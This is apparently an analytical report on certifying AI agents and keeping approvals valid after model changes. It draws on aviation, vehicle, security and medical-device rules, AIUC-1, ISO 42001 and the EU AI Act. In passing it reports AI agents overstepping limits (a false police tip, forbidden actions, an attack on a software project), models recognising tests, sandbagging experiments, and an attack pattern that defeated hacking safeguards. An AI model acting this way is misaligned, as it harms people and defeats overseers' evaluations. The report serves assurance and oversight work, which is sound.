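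Under Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a changed version of a certified product can go through maintenance if the change is minor, meaning that it does not affect the assurance that the evaluation provided. A major change requires re-evaluation. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity Guidance* (2024) presents maintenance as an alternative to "detailed and costly re-evaluation". To get a changed version maintained, the developer writes an impact analysis report. *Assurance Continuity* sets out how to classify the change, analyse its effects and present the results.

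IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese scheme, accepts a change for maintenance only if the developer can verify, without a third-party evaluation, that the change doesn't harm the assurance. The change must also stay within the security functions that the evaluators examined. The number of altered lines doesn't decide whether a change is minor.

If the smart card uses the new library only to log temperatures for diagnostics, the developer might show that the change is minor. But if the card relies on the library's filtered readings to detect tampering and erase its keys, the developer would have trouble vouching for the library alone.

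Japan also has a rule against gradual drift. After several rounds of maintenance, the developer must compare the product with the originally certified version as well as with the last one. According to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, maintenance doesn't change the expiry date, so a company can't extend an old evaluation indefinitely through minor changes.

### Medical devices

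The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a device in advance. The device maker submits a predetermined change control plan. According to Zietsman, this plan defines the kinds of change an AI algorithm may undergo and the performance standards that determine when the maker must return to the FDA. A change that fits the plan needs no new submission.

Suppose the heart monitor's plan allows a new signal filter (all details here are invented). The plan requires the updated monitor to detect at least 95% of irregular heartbeats in a fixed set of recordings, with no more false alarms than the original. If the monitor detects 96% and meets the false-alarm limit, the maker can release the update. If it detects only 94%, the maker has to go back to the FDA. If the update also lets the monitor estimate blood pressure, it falls outside the plan whatever the score, because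 the plan covers only filtering.

The maker knows the requirements before it starts work, so it can't relax them after seeing a disappointing result. The FDA has to judge the plan without seeing the new library.

### The four systems side by side

The table compares the four systems. For aviation, it uses the rules for tools. The last row gives the outcome for the invented library.

| | Aviation tools | Road vehicles | Security products | Medical devices |
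|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has approval | A tool in a stated environment | The manufacturer's update procedure and each vehicle type | One version of a product | A device together with a plan for changes |
| How people identify the version | Tool version, environment and requirements | RXSWIN, with a register of versions and hashes | The version named as certified or maintained | The original device and the changes its plan allows |
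| Who judges a change | The applicant, who must prove that old evidence still holds | The manufacturer first, then the authority if the change affects the approval | The developer in a report, which the scheme reviews | The FDA in advance; the maker applies the plan |
| What triggers a new assessment | A changed tool, or an environment that is not shown to be equivalent | A modification that the authority wants tested | A major change | A change outside the plan or below its standards |
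| The new library (illustration) | Requalification, limited by an impact analysis | Usually a register entry if steering is unaffected; otherwise a notice to the authority and perhaps new tests | Maintenance if the effect is minor; re-evaluation if tamper detection depends on it | Release if the plan covers the filter and the tests succeed |

In three of the four systems, engineers have to trace what the library affects. The medical plan depends less on tracing because it specifies a test of the finished device.

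### Replacing the model in an AI agent

Suppose the invoice agent's model is the component replaced. The aviation rule requires requalification because the tool has changed. The vehicle rule depends on whether the old test results still cover the product, and here they don't. Under Common Criteria, the change is major because the developer can't vouch for a new model without fresh evaluation. A medical-style plan could allow the change, but only if the new model met the plan's standards.

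All four systems therefore require new evidence. In the aviation and Common Criteria analyses, the next step is to decide which of the old evidence still applies, but a new model gives little basis for deciding. An engineer can show that the airspeed library feeds only three functions, but nobody can show that retraining changed only how a model reads dates, because the same weights contribute to all its decisions. The customer in Zang's account had no design document from which to predict that the upgraded agent would be less resistant to hidden instructions.

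Zietsman says that DO-178C doesn't work for AI systems because they are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. This explanation combines two problems, random variation and a lack of traceability. Testers can deal with the first by running each scenario many times. But even if a model always gave the same answer, engineers couldn't trace the effects of retraining, because no chain of requirements leads to particular weights. A European aviation report that Zietsman quotes comes closer to describing the second problem when it calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

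In one aviation case, a neural network can do without such a chain. ACAS Xu is a system that helps drones avoid collisions, and its specification is a look-up table. Developers can prove mathematically that a neural network's output matches the table for every possible input, and they could repeat the proof if they retrained the network. The invoice agent has no comparable table, because no one can list the correct response to every email a supplier might send.

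The ACAS Xu proof also depends on assumptions, including perfect sensors and limits on how aircraft manoeuvre. If a sensor is faulty, the network may match the table exactly and still give bad advice. Zietsman therefore suggests that documents governing AI should list their assumptions and become invalid when an assumption fails, but calls this idea less mature than expiry dates or lists of triggering events.

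Aviation's rules are moving towards statistical evidence. According to Zietsman, the draft European standard ED-324, due in December 2026, replaces the tracing of code with a record of where data and models came from, and deterministic function with statistical limits on performance. This kind of evidence is closer to the failure-rate bounds for the invoice agent than to DO-178C's chain of requirements.

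### What carries over to agents

Some rules from these industries work for both parts of an agent, but others work only for the harness, whose code engineers can still follow.

| Rule | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|
| An approval number with a detailed register of versions | Works | Works if the provider identifies the exact version |
| Old approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it still applies | Works | Works, but the proof has to come from new runs |
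| A change plan agreed in advance | Works | Works, although the plan can specify only the tests |
| Comparison with the original version, and an expiry date that updates don't extend | Works | Works |
| Impact analysis that limits retesting to affected parts | Works where the code separates cleanly | Fails, because any behaviour may have changed |
| A separate number for each subject, such as steering or brakes | Works for separate tools | Fails, because one model contributes to every subject |

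Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer is the easiest practice to apply to AI agents because it doesn't require knowing how a model works. After a model change, the manufacturer would have to stop its agent until it had safety evidence for the new version. This could delay an urgent security fix, so the rule should include a faster process for changes whose effects engineers can trace, such as a repair inside the payment tool.

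A change plan could also cover new models. For the invoice agent, the plan might allow any new version from the same provider if it breaks no safety rule and a large enough sample shows that its failure rate is at most 2 percentage points above the original's. The plan would not cover a new tool or a higher payment limit.

Such a plan gives weaker assurance than the one for the heart monitor. The monitor's maker chooses the new filter and can describe it to the FDA. The invoice agent's manufacturer rents its model and doesn't know what the provider will change, so whoever approves the plan can review only the test that each new version must pass. If the test scenarios miss a kind of failure, every later version could have that failure and still pass. The plan should therefore require new scenarios for each update and specify who writes them.

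If an over-the-air update to a vehicle fails or is interrupted during installation, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer could apply the same rule to its invoice agent when a new AI model fails its tests. It could return to the old model if the provider still offered it. Otherwise, the safe state would be for the clerk to handle every invoice.

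### Certifying the instructions

Because aviation's rules don't fit AI systems, Zietsman proposes applying them instead to the documents that govern these systems, such as company policies, agents' system prompts and the instruction files that coding agents read. The text of these documents stays the same until someone edits it, so a reviewer can check it without running the model.

Zietsman derives three requirements from DO-178C and DO-330. First, every rule in the document should come with a way to check whether the agent follows it. Second, the document should specify what evidence is sufficient. Third, the document should state when it stops being valid, and the company using the agent should have to show that the document still applies. For the invoice agent, "refer suspicious invoices to the clerk" would be too vague. The prompt would have to define "suspicious", name the ledger check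 that reveals a missed referral, and require a new review when the model or the bank tool changes.

As evidence that current practice falls short, Zietsman reports the scores five AI models gave 34 real instruction files on seven principles. Thirty-two files scored below 3.5 out of 7, and none stated when it would expire.

The missing expiry conditions are a more useful finding than the total scores, since anyone can check a file for them. The companies may still have had such conditions in a contract or a release procedure. The total scores are harder to interpret because Zietsman designed the scale, acknowledges that this makes the argument partly circular, and has no data linking low scores to failures. Also, since every file got zero for expiry, each needed 3.5 of the remaining 6 points to reach the threshold.

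Zietsman also goes too far in writing that if even aviation has no such requirements for AI documents, their absence in less rigorous sectors "follows with certainty". A less rigorous sector could still have acted sooner on AI. Zietsman's survey of eight other sectors is better evidence, and it found no such requirements there either.

The main proposal is sensible but limited. With a complete prompt, testers have clear rules to test and the company knows when to test again. The prompt can't show that a new model will follow those rules, and Zietsman doesn't claim that it can. Gemma 4, for instance, still carried out forbidden actions when Zhan and colleagues gave it the full permission rules.

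An expiry condition is also better placed in the signed certificate than in a prompt that only the model reads, because the gateway in front of the bank can then enforce the condition whatever the model does.

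## What do today's certificates and laws for AI agents cover?

Companies can already buy outside assessments of their AI agents, and vendors have begun to advertise the results. BlackLine, whose software runs financial operations, announced in November 2026 that it had earned a certificate called AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). If a manufacturer rents its invoice agent from such a vendor, its finance director needs to know what the assessors examined, because some schemes assess an agent and others assess an application or the company behind it.

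AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three further assessments, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for how a company manages AI. The last row of the table covers an assessment by the testing firm NCC Group of a gateway from the British company FIOR. The gateway controls agents but is not itself an agent. A dash marks a point that Biometric Update's article does not specify.

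| Scheme | Object | What assessors examine | Version named? | Duration | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Agents that the vendor selects | Behaviour under attack; code, settings and logs; company policies | Not in the vendors' announcements discussed below | Annual audit, with new tests every quarter | The published process has no separate step |
| BSI, biometric systems | A high-risk biometric system | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | Yes, in the technical documents | Up to four years under EU law | The certifier reviews changes that could affect compliance |
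| BSI, language-model performance | A finished application | Quality of the text it produces | – | – | – |
| BSI, risk management | A product, model, module or system | How well the developer controls its risks | – | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Policies and processes, on paper and in practice | No | Three years, with yearly checks | More frequent checks if the management system changes materially |
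| NCC Group on FIOR's gateway | A security product | 72 claims about the product's own security | Yes, 26.2 | That version only | Reassessment of later releases |

### AIUC-1 and the agents it covers

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser compares the standard's ambition to that of SOC 2, a report many business customers request on a service company's general controls. SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection.

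*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the documents and safeguards and helps the vendor close them. It then runs adversarial tests for invented answers, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor judges the evidence against the standard. Under the arrangement Schellman (2026) announced in February, AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report.

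In this process, auditors examine more than a company's policies. They review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), another accredited audit firm, and Schellman says the technical tests evaluate the system in production. An agent's permissions and safeguards can therefore affect its result, as a buyer needs them to in a test of safeguards.

The public announcements are much less precise. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, says its "Field Agents" have the certificate but names no model or version. UiPath, which makes automation software, doesn't name a model or version either. Its certificate covers a "suite" that includes three named products, which outside evaluators tested on more than 2,000 risk scenarios.

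If the 2,000 scenarios were independent random runs and produced no failures, a buyer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.15%. If the scenarios were split equally among the three products, the bound for each product would be about 0.45%. UiPath's announcement doesn't give the number of failures or explain how the testers chose the scenarios, so a buyer can't calculate either bound. The scenarios are also adversarial, so the results would be weak evidence of how the products perform in ordinary work.

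Several of these announcements concern platforms, to which customers may add their own instructions and tools. Suppose the manufacturer builds its invoice agent on a certified platform. AIUC may have tested the vendor's agents thoroughly, but it hasn't tested the manufacturer's payment rules or its connection to the bank. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

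The permitted actions also need a precise description. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention ordinary forms. The model filled in a police tip form about an unsolved killing and falsely claimed to have seen someone near the scene. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators. Brinsa concludes that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and controls, and that a change in any of them should reopen the approval.

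None of the four steps in Schellman's description deals with a model that changes after certification. If a vendor replaced the model the day after a quarterly test, the new model could run for about three months before the next test. At the very large company with 10,000 runs a day, that is about 900,000 runs. The vendor's contract with AIUC may require the vendor to report such a change sooner, so the finance director should ask to see any clause that does. She should also ask for the latest quarterly results because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

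The standard also changes. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from the customer-service company Fin, describes it as "refreshed quarterly". Frequent updates help the tests keep up with new attacks, but two vendors certified six months apart may have faced different requirements. A certificate should therefore name both the edition of the standard and the version of the agent.

### AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2

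In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, launched an offering that *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as joint SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

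For the invoice agent's vendor, the SOC 2 part could show that only authorised employees can read customers' payment records, while the AIUC-1 part could show how the agent responded to invoices with hidden instructions. Good results in the SOC 2 part are no evidence about the AIUC-1 part, so the finance director would have to read both.

Buyers who check a public register can also wrongly assume that a certificate covers a whole company. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, lets a company add an AIUC-1 mark to its entry in the alliance's security register, but the certificate covers only the agents that the company submitted.

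### Applications, risk controls and management systems

BSI's three assessments also examine different things. The one for language-model performance covers finished applications such as chatbots and summarisation tools, including the company's own data, prompts and guardrails. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. The customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses. Such an assessment could show that the invoice agent writes accurate notes to the clerk, but it would not reveal a duplicate payment, which appears only in the bank ledger.

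The risk-management assessment examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product. It uses ISO/IEC 23894 and a framework from the US standards agency NIST. Companies that pass receive a certificate and BSI's "Mark of Trust". A developer could have good procedures for finding duplicate payments and still sell an agent that makes too many of them, so a buyer would want test results as well.

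The biometric assessment follows a procedure in the European Union's AI Act. BSI is running it as a pilot because it is not yet a "notified body", an organisation that may issue certificates under the Act. Until it becomes one, the assessment only helps companies prepare. Biometric Update warns that a readiness assessment, a technical test or a voluntary certificate cannot replace a legally required certificate.

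ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the whole company. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which auditors first review the management system's documents and design, then check whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years. Under the *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) of UL, one certifier, auditors return every year, or more often because of risk or material changes to the management system.

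A new AI model doesn't necessarily change that system. If the vendor approves the invoice agent's new model under its usual procedure, the vendor's ISO certificate remains valid, even if the new model starts paying invoices twice. The certificate is still useful because the auditors may have checked the approval procedure, much as an authority audits a car maker's procedure for software updates.

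### A result that names its version

FIOR's gateway sits between agents and a company's other systems. It identifies each agent and blocks actions outside its permissions. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group examined 72 security claims about version 26.2. The assessment method comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which approves the testing firms but doesn't run the assessments.

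Assessors review the vendor's evidence and mark each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. For version 26.2, they found no unmet claims and no assumptions. Their one doubt was whether people with disabilities could install, use and maintain the product securely. The findings apply only to this version, so FIOR needs a reassessment for later releases.

This result is precise but narrow, because the assessment tests only whether the gateway can protect itself from attack. It doesn't test whether every advertised function works or whether the gateway stops every kind of harmful action by an agent. If the manufacturer put this gateway in front of its bank, the 72 claims would give it some confidence that an attacker couldn't easily take over the gateway. The manufacturer would still have to test whether the gateway blocks a €6,000 payment and whether the agent makes sensible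 decisions about the payments the gateway allows.

The report also includes details that a buyer wouldn't learn from the label FIOR may now use. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's company, but the report describes encrypted connections from the gateway to a system that FIOR hosts. It doesn't specify what data they carry.

### Changed systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring of individuals and some kinds of biometrics. The requirements would usually apply to an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the list.

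The provider of such an agent must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and security. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, which in ISO's terms produces a declaration rather than a certification. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. The body's certificate lasts at most four years, and the provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance.

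A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the Act defines this as a change after the system goes on the market that satisfies the following condition:

the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment, **and** the change affects compliance **or** alters the intended purpose

Suppose, in an invented example, that the recruitment agent's provider replaces its model without having planned to. The instructions for use state that the agent wrongly rejects at most 4% of qualified applicants. If the new model wrongly rejects 6%, the change affects compliance and the provider has to assess the agent again. If it wrongly rejects 3% and meets all the other requirements, the change isn't substantial. The provider has to test the new model to find out which case applies, even though it may then avoid the formal procedure.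 If the same agent starts recommending which employees to dismiss, its purpose has changed and the provider needs a new assessment, whatever the error rate.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use isn't substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This rule resembles the US change plans for medical devices. It suits a recruitment agent that adjusts its ranking within stated limits, but fits less well when a provider rents its model and can't describe future versions. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes, but it doesn't settle how specific the plan has to be.

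A company that buys a high-risk agent and substantially modifies it becomes its provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act and takes on the provider's duties. An employer that gives its recruitment agent a new purpose can't rely on the original vendor's assessment.

These rules are not yet fully in force. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, the start date is 2 August 2028.

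### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those that power many agents. Developers can follow the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, which could pose large-scale risks. For each one, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

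The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. Such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable.

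Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, and the code sets several conditions for it. They must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on relevant light-weight benchmarks where a higher score means more dangerous ability. Developers must also know of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would be likely to raise the risk. If a model qualifies, the code also doesn't require outside evaluators for that risk.

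This allows some evidence to carry over from one model to the next, but a lightweight benchmark could miss a change in behaviour. A new model may be no better than its predecessor at writing malicious code but more willing to use it without permission. The condition about tendencies addresses this only if the developer has looked for the difference. OpenAI's and AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave opposite results, so the choice of test could decide whether a model qualifies. Exempting the model from outside evaluation removes a check on the developer's choice of test.

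The code also applies to models, not to the agents that other companies build with them, so the finance director would still need her own tests.

### Who has a reason to be strict?

AIUC writes its standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated and often gave ratings that were too high.

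According to Zeltser, the standard leaves "AI agent" undefined, so the vendor can choose what to submit under that name. The vendor also picks the auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, and a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. The AICPA's involvement doesn't guarantee a solution, since SOC 2 has had the same problem. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) devoted an April podcast to technology vendors' promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports.

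AIUC also helps vendors close gaps before it tests their agents. Closing real gaps makes an agent safer, but a vendor that learns the test scenarios in advance can tune its agent to them. Some vendors also contribute to the standard, including UiPath, which calls itself a "Founding Technical Contributor". These vendors know how agents fail in practice, but they also benefit from requirements that their own products can meet.

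AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on bad certificates because they also insure the agents. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describe this as the tester having "skin in the game". The founders also argue that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial tests or doesn't, which leaves less room for a lenient auditor. This second argument is weaker because AIUC chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass.

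The first argument depends on how much of a loss AIUC would bear. Suppose a doubtful agent applies for a certificate. Let F be the profit from certifying and insuring it, before any claims, L the size of a possible insured loss, q the probability of that loss, and s the share that AIUC pays. Refusing the certificate is the more profitable choice if

s × q × L > F

With invented figures of F = €50,000, L = €5 million and q = 2%, the expected loss is €100,000. If AIUC pays all of it, refusing is more profitable than certifying. If AIUC pays 20% and other insurers pay the rest, its expected loss is €20,000 and certifying is more profitable. Damage to its reputation would make leniency less profitable. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the Lloyd's of London market backs AIUC's insurance. A buyer should therefore ask who would pay for a loss.

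Insurance gives AIUC a reason to prevent only the losses that its policies cover. If a policy excludes payments to the wrong supplier, AIUC gains little from testing for them rigorously. An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by raising the premium or adding an exclusion, without changing the certificate. Insurance does give AIUC an incentive to be careful, but that incentive would be more convincing if AIUC published the share of losses it bears, its exclusions and the number of agents it has refused.

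Insurance can also depend on the agent's version. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Under such a policy, the manufacturer could lose its cover by replacing the invoice agent's model, even if the agent's certificate remained valid. The manufacturer should check both the policy and the certificate before the update.

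Separating the tester from the insurance seller would not remove every conflict. Outside evaluators often need the developer's consent to examine a model before release. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, for reasons it has not explained. Evaluators with access can also interpret the same evidence differently from the developer. When Anthropic and AISI replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, Anthropic's newer models started the attack in 0% to 13% of runs, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test, while AISI thought the reason was unclear. Buyers would not have learned of this disagreement from a scheme that relied only on the developer's interpretation.

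### Do certified agents cause less harm?

Fieldguide's announcement quotes Dattani saying that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Evidence for this claim would include figures comparing incidents or insurance claims among certified agents with those among similar uncertified agents. We found no such figures in the announcements from AIUC's partners and customers or in the coverage of AI insurance, so whether certification reduces harm is an open question.

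Comparing incident rates between certified and uncertified agents would require many agents. For example, if 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones had a serious incident each year (invented rates), researchers would need roughly 1,800 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They would also have to account for differences between vendors. Careful vendors may be more likely to seek a certificate, so certified agents could have fewer incidents even if certification had no effect.

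Insurers may eventually collect these data from claims, but Bloomberg Law describes the loss history for AI as limited. For now, insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, according to Hindustan Times. An insurer's willingness to cover an agent therefore only weakly confirms the agent's test results, because the insurer may have relied on the same kind of test.

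## Can scenario tests show that an agent is safe in general?

At best, the finance director's certificate supports a claim about an average: on invoices like those in the sample, the agent fails at less than a certain rate. General safety is a stronger claim. It covers every situation the agent may meet in its job, including kinds that nobody listed or sampled and situations that a fraudster creates to defeat it. If f(s) is the probability that the agent behaves unacceptably in situation s, the two claims are

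sampled claim: the average of f(s) over the distribution D is at most p

general claim: f(s) is at most p for every situation s within the operational envelope

An agent can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time on certain inputs. Suppose it always pays the wrong account when an invoice has an unusual feature found on one invoice in 1,000. This fault adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average failure rate, but a fraudster who learns of it can succeed every time.

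Scenario tests alone can't establish the general claim. They can make it more credible, and other kinds of evidence can establish parts of it.

### Why varied trials raise confidence

Engineers routinely trust products in conditions they never tested. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this often works outside software. Designers can build a product to withstand more stress than it will meet, debug a prototype for a long time, keep the design simple, and change little from one generation to the next. A bridge that has carried 60 tonnes will probably carry 20, because steel responds to load in a continuous way.

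Software lacks this continuity. A program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them, as the invoice agent with the planted €50,000 limit did. Most software also has no known quantity like load, where passing a test at a high value would guarantee passing all the easier cases.

Testers can still borrow the idea of varied trials. Suppose they identify 50 kinds of difficulty, such as partial deliveries, foreign currencies and forged letterheads. They hold back 20 at random and let the developers work with the other 30. If the agent passes on all 20, it has probably learned something more general than how to handle the 30.

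Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar question, whether a development method that has succeeded n times will succeed again. For someone who starts with no opinion, the expected chance of another success is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With 20 kinds, the result is 21/22, or about 95%. To reach 99.9%, the testers would need 998 kinds. The formula also assumes that the next kind comes from the same population as the others, which is doubtful if a fraudster invents it.

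Hostile scenarios also provide evidence about how hard the agent is to attack. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to make the agent pay the wrong account and fail, that is better evidence that no easy attack exists than thousands of ordinary invoices processed correctly.

### Failures too rare to find

For the most serious failures, the amount of testing required can be impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. The table shows how long engineers would expect to wait for a single failure.

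| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

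t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore one half. Applying this to runs instead of hours, after 300 clean runs the invoice agent would have about an even chance of completing the next 300 without a failure, and about one chance in eleven of completing the next 3,000. A more optimistic estimate requires other evidence, and extreme claims must rest almost entirely on that evidence.

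Fixing each fault as it turns up helps less and less, because the faults that occur most often tend to appear first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the flight requirement would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

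A company might avoid this testing by having a second AI model check every payment. If each model misses one bad invoice in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. But some bad invoices are hard for both models, so their mistakes are not fully independent. Suppose 1% of bad invoices are hard, and each model independently misses 10% of those and none of the rest. Each model still misses one bad invoice in 1,000, but both miss the same one once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

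Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found this kind of dependence in ordinary software. When 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs too.

These objections are weaker for an office agent than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would meet their requirement. The invoice agent isn't a real-time system either, and testers can run many copies at once. To show with 95% confidence that it makes a disastrous payment in fewer than one in 10 million runs, they would need about 30 million runs without such a payment.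 If each run took one minute and cost €0.10 (invented figures), 1,000 copies would finish in three weeks, at a total cost of €3 million.

Even with the money for the tests, the testers would need 30 million realistic invoices with known correct answers and a grader that misses almost no errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observe that cheap simulation has eased the old limit on the number of tests, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader now matter more. They also correct readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required.

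### Kinds of situation that nobody listed

Testers can sample the population of invoices from the past six months, but they can't sample everything that could happen to an accounts department. If a new law next year changes how suppliers must state their bank details, no sample taken today can include invoices issued under that law.

Testers can use a random sample of invoices to estimate how common the kinds it missed are. The standard Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the sample size. If six of the 300 sampled invoices were each the only one of their kind, about 2% of further invoices from the same population should be of kinds the testers haven't seen. The estimate depends on how finely the testers define a kind, and it doesn't cover kinds that don't exist yet.

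The manufacturer can also rely less on the list by making the agent refer unfamiliar invoices to the clerk. The agent must then recognise that an invoice is unfamiliar, which is easy for an unknown currency code but hard for a new type of fraud that looks like an ordinary invoice.

### Training towards the test

Developers who know the test scenarios can tune the agent to them without intending to cheat, because fixing every failure makes the agent unusually good at those scenarios.

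OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. These measures address memorised answers, but developers can still train on the same type of scenario as the private ones, and a private suite becomes less private each time a vendor learns its score and tries again.

Training can improve a model's behavior in some settings but not in others. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard training with human feedback made a badly behaved model act well in chat tests, but not in tasks where it worked as an agent. Anyone who tested the model only in chat would have thought the training had succeeded.

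Training an agent to resist many kinds of fraud makes it safer, and broader training can produce broader improvement. To find out how far the improvement extends, testers need new kinds of scenarios, not just reworded versions of the training material.

### Attackers don't sample at random

A fraudster looks for an invoice that fools the agent rather than picking one at random, and he can reuse it once he finds it. Whether the agent is safe in general therefore depends on its worst case, which an average test result doesn't describe.

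While testing GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking misuse, experts at AISI found one attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They also built a custom harness that reused the pattern throughout long tasks. A test with simple one-off requests would have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard test should match the adversary described in the claim, use the strongest credible attack, and state the budget.

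The attacker's budget can greatly affect a test's result. In another AISI evaluation, which measured how well models attack simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. If a fraudster uses such a model against the invoice agent, a test with a smaller budget than the fraudster's is weak evidence of how likely the attack is to succeed.

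Hostile testing can support a claim such as "a team of four specialists with full knowledge of the harness spent three weeks trying to redirect a payment and failed". That claim is useful to a company that expects less capable attackers, but it isn't evidence that no successful attack exists. A more capable model may find one next year for much less money.

### Models that recognise a test

All these difficulties would exist even if the agent behaved the same way in tests and at work, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for one form of this problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. It gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by making clear that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release.

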